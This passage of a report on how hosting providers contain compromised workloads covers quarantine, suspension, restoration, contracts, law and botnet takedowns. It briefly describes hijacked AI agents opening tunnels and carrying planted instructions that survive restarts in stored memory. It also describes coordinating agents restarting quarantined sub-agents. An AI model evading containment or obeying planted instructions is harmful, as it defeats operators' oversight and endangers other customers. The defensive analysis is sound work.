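Blocking new connections may leave existing ones open. AWS's *Source containment* explains that its firewall tracks the connections it has allowed and keeps passing their traffic after the rules change. An attacker with an open tunnel into the server, like the one the ROME agent created, could keep using it. AWS's script switches the server to temporary rules that allow all traffic before it applies the restrictive ones. Vectra AI's *Your AWS has been breached* helps explain why. The firewall doesn't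 track connections under rules that allow all traffic in both directions, so the restrictive rules can then cut them. The temporary rules briefly open the server to connections from anywhere. A host that controls the virtual switch on the physical machine can avoid this exposure by discarding the server's traffic there.

Credentials need separate treatment because copies may already have left the server. Cloud servers often use temporary, automatically renewed credentials, and detaching these from the server doesn't cancel a stolen copy. ExamLab, a site that prepares people for AWS's certification exams, describes a rule that blocks any temporary credential issued before a chosen time. Other servers with the same permissions would also have to fetch new credentials, which could briefly interrupt them. For keys from other companies, the host can only tell the owner which ones the agent might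 have copied.

The host should also decide when to review the quarantine. AWS's *Containment* lists criteria from the US standards agency NIST, including the potential damage, the need for evidence, the effect on services and how long the measure will last. One example is an emergency workaround that staff remove after four hours. If nobody reviews the quarantine, a measure the host meant as a brief precaution may leave the customer without the service for weeks.

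### Containers and their neighbours

Containers on the same machine share an operating system, so a provider that finds a compromised container also has to consider the machine. AWS advises isolating both the affected group of containers and the machine that runs it. Google Cloud's *Exploring container security* suggests copying the machine's disk, moving the other workloads elsewhere and then quarantining the machine.

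If the isolation has held, as it did at Modal in July, the provider does not need to move everyone. But Microsoft investigated a case where attackers broke into Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows, and from there reached the control interface of Docker, the software that manages containers. Through it they could read other containers' settings and passwords. Isolating only the Kestra container would have left those passwords usable.

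Moving neighbouring workloads off the agent's machine can disrupt them. Some virtual machines can move while running, but containers usually have to restart, which interrupts their users' sessions. The move can also spread the compromise if a neighbouring workload is already infected. If the agent could have altered a workload, the provider should start it again from its original software and replace its credentials, rather than copy its running state to a healthy machine.

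### What survives pausing, copying and deleting

Cutting off the network does not stop programs that are already running. Alert Logic warns that malware on an isolated server may still encrypt files, look for an open port or delete itself. The provider can prevent this by pausing the machine, if the hosting product allows it.

| Step | Evidence | Customer's data | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
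| Pause | Disk and memory stay | Stays | Can resume, though outside connections may have expired |
| Copy the disk only | Files and saved logs | A copy from that moment | Continues on the original; a restored copy has only saved progress |
| Copy disk and memory | Both | A copy from that moment | A restored copy can continue from that point |
| Stop or restart | Memory disappears; a permanent disk stays | Saved files stay | Lost, except for saved progress |
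| Delete | Only copies and logs kept elsewhere | Lost without a backup or separate disk | Lost, except for progress saved elsewhere |

Memory is especially useful for investigating an agent because it can hold the current conversation, including the planted instruction, as well as decrypted keys and programs that were never on the disk. These contents also make a copy of the memory sensitive, so the provider should encrypt it and limit who can open it.

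Containers can lose files as well as memory. Wiz's *Understanding Kubernetes security incidents* notes that they may last only seconds, and recommends capturing their changed files, memory and logs before they end. For very short-lived agents, a provider would have to start the capture automatically when an alarm goes off.

Google Cloud and AWS give slightly different advice about deletion. Google Cloud advises customers against ending or restarting a suspicious workload, because doing so alerts the attacker and destroys evidence. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* gives customers the option of replacing a container or isolating it for inspection. AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance* recommends deleting and replacing a virtual server if the customer can't identify and stop the unauthorised activity.

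A host should pause the workload or copy its disk, and leave deletion to the customer, unless keeping the material would be unlawful. The customer can reasonably choose deletion if the data is stored elsewhere, but the host usually doesn't know whether it is.

### Amazon's quarantine for exposed keys

When AWS finds a customer's access key exposed in public, it can also automatically quarantine the user identity behind the key by attaching a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine. The policy blocks certain actions, such as starting new servers or creating more keys, even if the customer had previously allowed them. The user can still do anything else it could do before. AWS says the aim is to limit fraudulent charges without affecting the customer's existing resources.

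The cloud consultant Hercz, in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, tested how quickly this happens. On 21 March 2023, he deliberately published a key on the code-sharing site GitHub:

| Time | Event | Since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33:12 | Hercz publishes the key | 0 seconds |
| 12:34:19 | AWS attaches the policy | 67 seconds |
| 12:34:32 | A stranger starts using the key | 80 seconds |
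| 12:35:08 | AWS emails Hercz | 116 seconds |

AWS acted 13 seconds before the stranger did. The email arrived 36 seconds after the first use, so a notification alone could not have prevented it, even if Hercz had responded immediately.

The test shows how fast the policy arrived but is weak evidence of how well it works. Hercz had given the key permission only to list the contents of one storage folder, so the stranger's calls would have failed even without the quarantine. Hercz also ran only one test, on a site that many people scan for keys. He thinks GitHub probably notified AWS, in which case AWS might take much longer to find a key published elsewhere.

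AWS's list of refused actions began with 28 entries in August 2020, some of which cover several actions. The second version had 60 when Hercz reproduced it. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reported about 29 additions in October 2024, including five for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Those additions brought the list to 89 entries. The third version, last edited in March 2026, has 99, and the newest entries include protections for encryption keys.

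Such a list lets much of the customer's software keep working, but the provider has to predict which actions a thief will misuse. AWS has added some actions only after attacks. Clark's employer, Sysdig, detected criminals mining cryptocurrency through several little-known Amazon services in September 2023, and AWS restricted actions in those services about 13 months later. Hercz warns that a thief with a powerful key could damage existing systems despite the quarantine.

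Each addition can also break something for an honest customer. The current list blocks requests to read stored files, which the version Hercz tested allowed. A web shop that fetches its product pictures with the quarantined identity could no longer load them, although its servers would keep running. An agent that uses the same identity to reach a model on Bedrock could no longer call that model to decide what to do next. This helps if someone has hijacked the agent, but it also stops an agent that is working properly and whose owner published the key by accident.

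Disabling the key completely would protect better against theft but disrupt more software. The quarantine gives the owner time to put a new key into each application before the old one stops working. In Hercz's case, AWS asked the owner to replace the key, check the account's records for misuse and reply to a support case. AWS said in its email that replying would restore access and prevent suspension of the account.

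### Confining infected customers to a repair page

There seem to be no published trials of quarantine at hosting providers. The closest evidence comes from three studies of a European internet provider that put home customers with infected devices in a "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 websites, including antivirus tools, Microsoft updates, webmail, online banks and a forum for elderly people. Any other web address led to a page that explained the problem and how to fix it.

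Customers could release themselves by filling in a form on that page, but after two quarantines within 30 days, they needed help from staff. The provider released everyone after 30 days, whether or not they had responded.

| Study | Quarantined | Emailed only | Not notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, various infections | 73% clean | No such group | No such group |
| 2019, Mirai infections | 92% clean | 77% clean | 74% clean |
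| 2019, vulnerable devices | 87% fixed | 75% fixed | 53% fixed |

*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,208 customers through 1,736 quarantines. After the first quarantine, 69% stayed clean, 4% were reinfected more than 30 days later, and 27% were still infected. Most quarantines lasted less than a day. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers couldn't tell how many customers would have cleaned their machines without being quarantined.

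Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, studied customers infected with Mirai, malware that attacks cameras, routers and other connected devices. They randomly chose 40 customers to quarantine, 40 to email and 43 to leave without a notice for 14 days. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection also stayed away for the following 21 days. The median infection lasted 26 hours with quarantine, 74 hours with email and 66 hours with no notice. The difference between quarantine and no notice was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to estimate its size precisely.

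The 74% figure for unnotified customers is surprisingly high. This may be partly because switching a device off usually removes Mirai. In the laboratory, however, most of the restarted devices were reinfected within an hour, one of them in under two minutes. The researchers could not explain why so few customers' devices were reinfected.

The third study concerned devices that attackers could misuse to amplify floods of traffic but had not necessarily infected. The walled garden had limited space, so the provider quarantined some customers, emailed others and left the rest alone. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a natural experiment covering 1,688 customers. Many of the unnotified customers' devices appeared in only one or two scans, so the 53% in the table probably includes devices that went offline without being fixed. Quarantine may therefore help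 more than the figures suggest.

About 10% of the customers in the 2018 study complained about the disruption, and 3% threatened to leave. Some ran small businesses on home connections, including shops, restaurants and a medical clinic. Card payments failed, and two shopkeepers said they had to close until the provider restored the connection. In the study of vulnerable devices, 11% of the notified customers complained.

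A hosting provider should expect more complaints, since more of its customers run businesses. The internet provider did not quarantine its business customers. In the Mirai study, only 58% of infections on its business network disappeared without a notice, and the median infection lasted 198 hours. The researchers suspect that businesses restart their devices less often. Hosted agents also run continuously, so a host shouldn't count on the problem to disappear by itself.

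Letting customers release themselves from quarantine worked fairly well in the 2018 study. Of those who released themselves after their first quarantine, 71% had cleaned up, compared with 75% of those whom staff released. A host would need a stricter check, because a thief who controls the customer's account could also end the quarantine. Confirming the release by telephone or with a second login factor would help.

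The quarantine notice also has to be believable. M3AAWG's *Use of a Walled Garden* requires internet providers to prove that the notice is genuine, offer ways to fix the problem and explain how to leave quarantine. A host could put the notice in the control panel customers already use to manage their servers. The host would also need staff at weekends. The internet provider in the 2018 study did not start quarantines on weekends, and some customers with Mirai infections asked for a way to reach the abuse team outside working hours.

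### When a restart brings the compromise back

Switching a device off usually removes Mirai because the malware runs only in the device's working memory. But an agent often keeps its memory in files on a disk, so it reads any planted instructions again when it starts. Dehghantanha lists several places where a compromise can persist. For each one, the table adds what a restart does and how the owner could repair it.

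| Where the compromise remains | After a restart | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Disappears, unless the agent saved it | Start a new conversation |
| Stored memory | The agent loads it again | Restore only notes that someone has checked |
| Searchable document collection | Returns when the agent finds the planted text | Remove the text and rebuild the search index |
| Working files | May run or influence the agent again | Rebuild from clean software |
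| Tokens | Still work from anywhere | Ask the issuer to revoke them |
| Other agents | May send the instructions back | Isolate those agents before reconnecting any |
| Software updates | May install the malicious code again | Block the update source until someone has checked it |

Pausing a compromised agent preserves the evidence, but it also preserves the compromise. If the service later resumes the session with its files and processes intact, the attack will resume too unless someone has repaired the session first.

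The order of repairs also matters. In another of Microsoft's cases, attackers altered RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search documents. They hid code in its startup files that recorded any model keys users added afterwards and could survive a restart. If an owner had replaced the stolen keys before cleaning the program, the attackers would have obtained the new ones as well. It is safer to revoke the old keys at once, rebuild the program from clean software, and only then enter new keys.

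A backup made before the agent misbehaved could also contain the planted instruction, because the agent may have read it weeks before acting on it. The owner could rebuild the agent with its original settings and restore business records separately from its notes. Someone should read the notes before the agent does. If the owner uses another AI model to check them, that model should have no credentials or tools, because instructions in the notes could hijack it too.

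### Agents running somewhere else

An agent may start sub-agents to handle parts of its task. These can run in other sandboxes, in other accounts or at another company. Quarantining the workload that triggered the alarm may not stop them, just as isolating the Modal container would not have stopped the July agents.

The provider can start with its management records, which show the machines and keys created with the suspect workload's credentials. It can then look for workloads that shared files or messages with the agent. A coordinating agent may treat a sub-agent's quarantine as an ordinary failure and start a replacement, so the provider should isolate the coordinator first, or isolate it and its sub-agents together.

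This search should have limits. If an agency runs agents for ten clients from one account, the shared account alone is weak evidence that all ten agents are compromised. The host should also quarantine any agent that read the suspect agent's notes after the first attack, but an agent that never exchanged anything with the suspect can probably keep running. If the suspect agent has sub-agents at other companies, the host can give its owner and those companies the addresses and times of the connections.

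### Half-finished tasks

Stopping an agent can also leave other people's systems inconsistent. Suppose an agent is moving 500 appointments from a clinic's old booking service to a new one, copying each appointment and then cancelling the original. If the host stops the agent just after the 300th copy, the new service has 300 appointments and the old one has 201, because the 300th appointment is in both.

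Restarting the agent can make this worse. If the owner restores a copy saved when the agent had moved 100 appointments, it may work from its saved list and book the next 200 a second time. Even a pause can cause mistakes, because the agent resumes with old information. A time slot that was free when the host paused the agent may have been taken since.

Some software limits the damage. Databases normally undo an unfinished group of changes if the connection drops, but this doesn't cover changes spread across several companies' services. Many payment services accept a unique number with each request, so repeating the request doesn't charge the customer twice. Agents' developers could use such numbers wherever services support them, and record completed steps outside the agent's machine.

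The hosting provider usually can't tell which tasks are unfinished, but it can give the owner the exact time of the cutoff and a list of the agent's most recent connections. Before restarting the agent, the owner should compare the systems it was changing and settle any action whose outcome is unclear.

The provider can also adjust how abruptly it cuts off the agent based on the strength of the evidence. If it has only a weak suspicion, it could block new connections immediately and give existing ones a minute to finish, which might let the agent cancel that last appointment. If the agent is already copying a stranger's database, the extra minute would mostly let it copy more data, so the provider should close all connections immediately.

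## Suspending the whole account

Suspension goes further than quarantine and disables the customer's whole account, including websites, databases and other agents unrelated to the alarm. The owner usually also loses access to the control panel and any backups kept there.

### What suspension switches off

How much a suspension stops depends on how the provider groups its customers' resources. Google Cloud groups the machines, data and permissions for a piece of work into a project, and one billing account can pay for many projects. Its *Project suspension guidelines* describe several kinds of suspension.

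| What Google disables | What stops |
|---|---|
| A project | All its workloads, and every user's access to it |
| A person's access to Google Cloud | That person's access to their projects, though Gmail still works; a project also stops if they are its only owner |
| A person's whole Google account | The same, plus other Google services such as Drive and Photos |
| A billing account | Every resource attached to it |

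An agency that pays for ten clients' projects through one Google Cloud billing account could lose all ten at once if Google suspends that account. Google suspends billing accounts for missed payments, suspected fraud and breaches of its terms, so a thief could trigger a suspension by running up a bill the customer can't pay. In *Urgent* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that an automated flag on one AI project in March locked them out of the whole Google Cloud console. Google's side of that case isn't public.

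Suspension doesn't immediately delete the customer's data. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it about 30 days later, though some stored files are deleted much sooner.

Even suspension can't reach keys to other companies' services or an agent whose loop runs elsewhere, as the July agents' loops did.

### When nothing less will do

A provider needs to suspend an account when it can't separate the attacker from the rest of the account. This can happen when the attacker holds the master credentials, meaning the login or key that controls everything in the account. The attacker can then start new machines as fast as the provider quarantines old ones, create more keys, lock out the owner and delete backups.

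Even then, the provider may be able to avoid suspending the whole account by ending all open sessions and freezing the management interface. The attacker can't start or delete anything there, while the customer's web shop keeps serving visitors. The provider can then quarantine only the workloads the attacker has altered. If its systems don't support these steps, or it can't tell which workloads are affected, it has to suspend the account until the real owner is back in control.

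Suspension is also the right response when the attacker opened the account. Such an account has no honest owner to protect, and quarantining one workload at a time would leave the attacker free to start others. But it is hard to be sure that an attacker opened the account, because a fraudster's new account can look much like an honest newcomer's, and most automated alarms are false when hostile accounts are rare.

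The theft of an ordinary key seldom justifies suspending the whole account. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges* reports that attackers got into Railway's build systems, stole customers' AI keys and cloud credentials, and used them to run up the charges. The companies that issued those keys may well have seen what looked like abuse by the victims. Revoking the stolen keys would have stopped the charges without taking the victims' other applications offline.

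### DigitalOcean and Raisup, May 2019

DigitalOcean's mining detector locked out Raisup, a small company, over a batch job. DigitalOcean published a timeline of the incident a few days later, with Raisup's permission.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May, 16:43 | Raisup starts ten servers, which run at about full processor load |
| 29 May, 18:24 | The detector locks the account and powers down its servers |
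| 29 May, 18:37 | Raisup answers the automatic support ticket and asks for an unlock |
| 30 May, 06:43 | An employee unlocks the account |
| 30 May, 09:49 | The detector locks it again |
| 31 May, 15:32 | A different employee refuses to restore it |
| 31 May, 19:21 | DigitalOcean restores it after complaints on social media |

In the 49 hours between the first lock and the final restoration, Raisup could use its account for about three.

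The detector combined processor load and the rapid creation of servers with facts about the account, such as its payment history and how its current spending compared with its total payments. A good payment history, the main safeguard, would normally have prevented automatic action, but Raisup had no payment history because it was running on promotional or other credit. The system treated this much like a bad record, although it was little evidence of whether Raisup was honest.

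The employee who unlocked the account forgot to mark it as approved for heavy processor use. When Raisup restarted the job, the same load set off the same detector. Raisup replied to the second lock within 20 minutes and then waited 29 hours for an answer. The employee who answered failed to recognise the false positive and cited a connection to an older account that used the same login key. Raisup received a standard message permanently denying access without explanation.

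DigitalOcean says that most people who appeal are abusers, which makes a lazy review look accurate. If nine in ten appeals came from abusers, an employee who refused every appeal would be right 90% of the time but would shut out every honest customer who appealed.

The company said it was considering several changes:

- Two employees would have to review an appeal before a final refusal.
- Staff would write a reasoned answer instead of using the standard refusal.
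- Software would no longer power down accounts more than 90 days old. Staff would review those cases.
- After an employee unlocked an account, automated checks would leave it alone for a set period.
- Appeals would go through the support team, which worked around the clock.

The temporary exemption would have prevented the second lock. Exempting the account only from the check that an employee has reviewed would be safer, because a port sweep could still raise an alarm. A second reviewer might have caught the wrongful refusal but would not have shortened the wait, which did more damage. Raisup spent about 41 of its 46 locked hours waiting for someone to answer.

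### Google Cloud and Railway, May 2026

Google Cloud lifted its suspension of Railway within minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway ran its customers' workloads on its own hardware, on AWS and on Google Cloud. It had moved most of its operations to its own hardware in 2025 but left its main database and API (the interface software uses to control the platform) on Google Cloud. According to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off 2m month customer without warning* (2026), Railway considered that an acceptable risk.

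On 19 May, an automated action at Google suspended Railway's production account along with many others. Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, but the machines stayed off and the disks remained inaccessible. All the disks were ready by 23:54, but the machines could not start recovering until the network came back at about 01:30. Railway restarted its services in stages and counts the outage as lasting until 06:14.

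The workloads on AWS and on Railway's own hardware never stopped running. Visitors reached them through Railway's edge proxies, machines that forward each request to the right workload. The proxies kept a temporary copy of the routes and refreshed it from a system on Google Cloud. That copy began to expire at 22:35, six minutes after Google had lifted the suspension, and visitors to these workloads started getting errors too.

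During the recovery, Railway's systems sent so many repeated requests to GitHub that GitHub rate-limited them, which temporarily blocked logins and new builds. Customers couldn't retrieve their database backups while Railway's dashboard and API were down. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) quotes one customer who made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

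The exact time of the suspension is unclear. Khanduri and De Arkland put it at 22:20, but in their log failures begin at 22:10 and Railway's staff identify the suspension as the cause at 22:19. Google may have applied the suspension in stages, or the stated time may be wrong. Access came back at 22:29, nine minutes after the stated time and 19 minutes after the first failure.

Google has not published an explanation. TechRadar reported, without naming a source, that Google had detected a surge of abuse, particularly cryptomining, across many accounts and had warned the affected users beforehand. Railway's report says that Google contacted no individual customers in advance. Both could be true if a general warning went to an address nobody at Railway monitored, but there is no public evidence of this.

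It is also unclear why Google flagged Railway's account. Railway runs its customers' software, so if one of them had been mining cryptocurrency on Google's machines, Google could have attributed the mining to Railway. Railway says only that Google flagged its account incorrectly.

### When the customer is also a provider

When Google suspended Railway's account, the outage affected everyone who hosted with Railway. An upstream provider can't identify a hosting platform by the size of its account, because a film studio may rent just as many machines for its own use.

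The upstream provider could mark the accounts of platforms that host other people's workloads and require a person to approve any suspension. Google already has a basis for identifying these accounts, because its October 2025 terms require customers who mainly host third-party content to publish rules, accept reports of violations and keep a monitored channel open for Google (Google Cloud, 2025). Google could use that channel to name the offending machine and ask the platform to stop the workload responsible. The platform can usually act more precisely than Google because it knows which of its customers is using the machine.

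Attackers might choose such platforms to gain time. The upstream provider can reduce that risk by giving a platform only minutes to respond to an active attack and quarantining the machine if the platform misses the deadline. Several of the platform's customers may share that machine, but quarantining it would still do far less harm than taking the whole platform down.

Platforms make similar mistakes with their own customers. Over's *Incident Report: February 11, 2026* describes how a new anti-fraud rule at Railway stopped about 3% of the platform's workloads, including databases. Railway had first tested the rule by flagging workloads without stopping them, and found no false positives. It began enforcing the rule in stages at 14:33 UTC. Engineers noticed the unexpected shutdowns 14 minutes later and began undoing the change nine minutes after that, but the last affected workload was not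 running again until 18:31.

The February mistake took almost four hours to repair even though Railway controlled every part of the system and reacted quickly. A provider that introduces a new suspension rule can limit the damage from errors by applying the rule to a few accounts first, waiting long enough for customers to complain, and capping the number of suspensions per hour. Google's action in May affected many accounts at once, so an hourly cap might have exposed the error before it reached Railway.

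### What the contracts allow

Standard contracts give large cloud providers wide freedom to suspend customers. The table compares AWS's agreement, updated in June (AWS, 2026), with Google Cloud's terms.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Security grounds | A risk to AWS or any third party, or possible harm to other customers | A need to protect its services or other customers, or suspected access by an outsider |
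| Other main grounds | Possible fraud or legal liability, material breach, unpaid bills | Legal requirements, breach of the usage rules, unpaid bills |
| Warning | AWS may suspend as soon as it gives notice | 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy, but none where immediate suspension is allowed |
| Extent | Any part of the services, or all of them | Any part of the services, or all of them |
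| Duration | No stated limit | Until the cause is resolved |
| Explanation | None required beyond the notice | On request, as soon as reasonably possible |

In most of these cases the provider needs only a reasonable belief or suspicion, so it can act before it has proof.

Google's 24-hour period protects customers less than it seems to. The acceptable use policy bans attacks, and a separate clause lets Google suspend immediately for any use that breaches the policy. Google can therefore wait a day or act at once, so an honest customer can't count on a warning.

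Neither contract requires the provider to try a narrower step first. An undated Google clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts* limited emergency suspensions "to the minimum extent required, and of the minimum duration", but Google's October 2025 terms have no such wording. Google Cloud's revision log (2026) lists no later change to the suspension section, and ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, found no change to that section in Google's September 2026 revision.

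That revision did add other powers. Google may now suspend a customer who pays by a delayed method, such as a bank transfer, if it reasonably considers non-payment likely. It may also end the contract immediately if it decides that a customer's serious breach can't be repaired.

The contracts cover AI agents mostly through general rules. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy explicitly covers customers' use of agents, so an agent that breaks into other Google customers' systems puts its owner in breach of the policy. AWS's suspension clause doesn't mention AI agents, but the agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, even if they didn't authorise it, unless AWS's breach caused it. The owner of a hijacked agent can therefore lose the account because of an attacker's actions.

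If a suspended AWS customer hasn't fixed the cause of the suspension after 30 days, AWS may terminate the agreement, and the customer doesn't get the usual 30 days afterward to retrieve data. An owner who is still disputing who controls the account could then lose the data as well.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts a reason to act against illegal material and requires them to explain any action they take. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material a customer stores with it if the host doesn't know about the material, or removes or blocks it promptly after finding out. The act doesn't set a deadline in hours. A report counts as knowledge if a careful provider could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal study, so a precise report of a phishing page may oblige the host to act. Hosts have no general duty to monitor their customers,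 but they can look for illegal material in good faith without losing their protection from liability.

Article 17 requires a host to send the customer a statement of reasons when it removes material, suspends a service or closes an account because the customer's material is illegal or breaches the host's terms. The statement must cover:

- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report
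- the legal or contractual ground
- the extent of the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers
- any use of automated tools
- how the customer can challenge the decision

The host must provide the statement by the date the restriction takes effect. It doesn't have to warn the customer beforehand, so the rule shouldn't delay containment or alert a fraudster. The duty doesn't apply if the material is deceptive bulk advertising or the host has no electronic contact details for the customer. Article 14 also requires hosts to be proportionate when they enforce their rules on customers' material, a requirement the AWS and Google clauses don't state.

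The act's complaint rules are much narrower, because they apply only to online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread their users' material to the public. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they can't leave the answer entirely to software. Users may also take the dispute to a certified outside body. According to the act's preamble, cloud and web hosting services generally don't count as platforms when they serve as infrastructure for someone else's site or application. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are mostly exempt too. The owner of a suspended virtual server would therefore usually have no right to an internal appeal under the act, though they could still go to court. A site that publishes its users' files, as Hugging Face does, is more likely to count as a platform.

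These rules fit attacks only partly, because they concern information. A phishing page, a stolen database or a stored piece of malware can be illegal content. The act's definition also includes information that is unlawful in relation to an activity, so it may cover a program that an agent uses to break into other systems. But password guessing is traffic, and if a host suspends an account only because of its traffic, it isn't clear that Article 17 applies, or that Article 6 protects the host from a claim by the school whose login machine the agent attacked. The host can avoid the uncertainty about Article 17 by sending a statement of reasons anyway, which would take little effort if the desk has already recorded its evidence.

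### How US law protects providers

No general US federal law requires a host to give reasons for suspending an account or to hear an appeal. The main laws protect providers that choose to act, and each covers only part of what a host does against an attacking agent.

Section 230 of the Communications Act protects a provider that in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied a related clause to security software that blocked another company's programs as potentially harmful. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court held that the protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. Neither case involved a host that shut down a customer's servers. A host that removes malware has a fairly good argument under Section 230, but as in the EU, the argument is weaker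 if the host objects to the account's traffic rather than to stored material. Section 230 also may not defeat a claim that the provider broke a specific promise. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), which concerned fraudulent advertisements, the same court let users' contract claims proceed.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to monitor their own systems for cybersecurity threats, and other people's systems with consent. It protects them from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing threat information if they follow its rules. The act also allows companies to take defensive measures, but doesn't protect them from lawsuits over those measures. It could therefore help a host that detects a compromised agent and tells the model company, but not one that suspends the wrong account. The act expired at the end of September 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily that November,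 so a provider needs to check that it is still in force before relying on it.

Copyright law has the clearest procedure for correcting a mistake. A host that removes material after a valid copyright notice is protected from the customer's claims, but to keep that protection it must generally restore the material 10 to 14 business days after the customer objects, unless the complainant sues. Customers whom a host wrongly accuses of hacking have no similar procedure, and ten business days would be far too long for a business whose servers are off.

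A provider's contract is probably its strongest protection against liability. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of Google Cloud's terms had a similar cap and excluded lost revenue. Under such a cap, a shop that pays $50 a month could recover at most $600, even if a mistaken suspension cost it a week of sales, unless the applicable law overrides the limit. Railway's customers were in an even weaker position because their contracts were with Railway, not Google.

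A provider therefore risks little financially by suspending an account too readily, beyond losing the customer. The legal protections let it act quickly, but they give it little reason to choose a quarantine that would harm fewer people.

### Appeals and restoration

An appeal should get a quick answer from someone who didn't make the original decision. If nobody is on duty to hear appeals, software should use throttling or quarantine instead of suspending established accounts. A provider could also make automatic suspensions temporary, for example by replacing each one with a quarantine of the suspect workloads after two hours unless an employee has confirmed the suspension. This would not suit an account whose master credentials the attacker holds, so the provider would need someone on call for those cases.

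agwa.name's *Google suspended SSLMate's cloud account again* describes a case similar to Raisup's. SSLMate, which provides website security certificates, appealed a Google suspension on a Friday. On Sunday, it received an automated email saying that its access was now completely suspended. Google restored most of its projects on Monday, shortly after the post about the case reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, and restored full access a few hours later. Google didn't explain the suspension or how to avoid another one.

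In both cases the customer got the account back after attracting public attention, which most small businesses can't do. But the public hears mainly about customers who complain loudly, so these cases don't show how often ordinary appeals fail. Providers could publish how many accounts they suspend, how many customers appeal, how many suspensions they reverse and how long reversals take.

Restoring an account too quickly can also be dangerous, because an attacker who holds the master credentials can answer the support ticket and may have replaced the owner's email address. The provider should check the person's identity using contact details from before the compromise. When someone loses access to a Google Cloud project, Google's staff write to every registered owner, wait at least 72 hours for a reply to each attempt, up to a week in total, and then ask for proof such as billing records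 and technical details. That is a long time for a business to be offline, but customers could speed up the check by registering a telephone contact and a recovery code in advance. During the check, the provider could restart workloads that it has good reason to think are clean, while keeping the management interface frozen.

The provider should also let the owner download their backups once it has confirmed their identity, even if the investigation continues, so they can reopen elsewhere. Customers can protect themselves by keeping a recent backup with another company. They should also add a second project owner, since Google doesn't suspend a project over one owner's disabled account if another owner is active.

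Before suspending an account, the provider should make the same record as before a quarantine, but for every machine in the account. It can then restore the account in order:

1. Keep the suspect workloads and credentials in quarantine.
2. Bring back the disks and the network.
3. Start the databases, then the applications that depend on them.
4. Restart agents and scheduled jobs in small groups.
5. Check that outside visitors can reach the services.
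6. Exempt the account temporarily from the check that wrongly flagged it.

Agents need the staggered restart because many will have overdue tasks. If hundreds wake at once and repeat their failed requests, other companies may limit or block them, as GitHub did with Railway. The final check is needed because a control panel can show a workload as running when nobody can reach it. The provider should time the whole sequence on a test account with realistic databases and traffic so that, before suspending a customer, staff know how long restoring the account would take.

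## What botnet takedowns achieved and whom they hurt

Hosting providers publish little about how well their suspensions work or how many innocent customers they hurt. Botnet takedowns are better documented publicly. In some, courts or network operators cut off a whole hosting company rather than just suspending an account.

A botnet is a group of compromised computers, called bots, that follow one operator's instructions. The malware on each bot typically contacts a command server at a fixed domain name or address, collects instructions and sends back results. The table lists the main ways to disrupt a botnet.

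| Method | What it stops | What remains | Who else it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the host | Every command server there | Infected machines, command servers elsewhere | The host's other customers |
| Seize domains | Bots that look up the command server by name | Infected machines, contact by other names or numeric addresses | Everyone who has a name under the same domain |
| Redirect bots to a sinkhole | The operator's contact with those bots | The malware on each machine | Innocent users whose traffic goes to the sinkhole too |
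| Send a stop command | The malware, until it starts again | The installed malware | Machine owners, if the command has side effects |
| Send a removal command | That piece of malware | Other malware, the weakness that let it in | Machine owners, if the removal goes wrong |

A sinkhole is a server that defenders put in the command server's place. It gives the bots no harmful orders and records their addresses so someone can warn the owners of the infected machines. Defenders often have to seize a domain first so the bots' traffic reaches the sinkhole.

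### McColo and 3FN: disconnecting a host

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several of the largest spam botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to the botnets with control centres there. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. In November 2008, the two networks that connected McColo to the internet withdrew their service after seeing evidence from a Washington Post investigation. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that the networks decided this themselves, without a court order.

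Attempts to deliver spam fell immediately after the disconnection, by about 60% according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* (2008). Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some mail companies counted only the spam that got past their blocklists, which had already been stopping most of the bots. Clayton confirmed the fall at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of its filters, which rejected mail to non-existent addresses, had caught up to 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection and caught about 50,000 a day afterwards.

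Four days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it to another network, Telia. Telia cancelled the connection within hours, but in that time the bots started sending spam again. They were still infected and had only stopped receiving commands. Spam began to climb two weeks after the original disconnection and took four months to return to its old level.

Neither Clayton nor Spamhaus mentions lawful customers who lost service at McColo, though nobody seems to have looked for them. Spamhaus did expect that the botnets' operators would infect many new computers to replace those that could connect only to McColo, and that police would lose track of any suspects they had been watching there.

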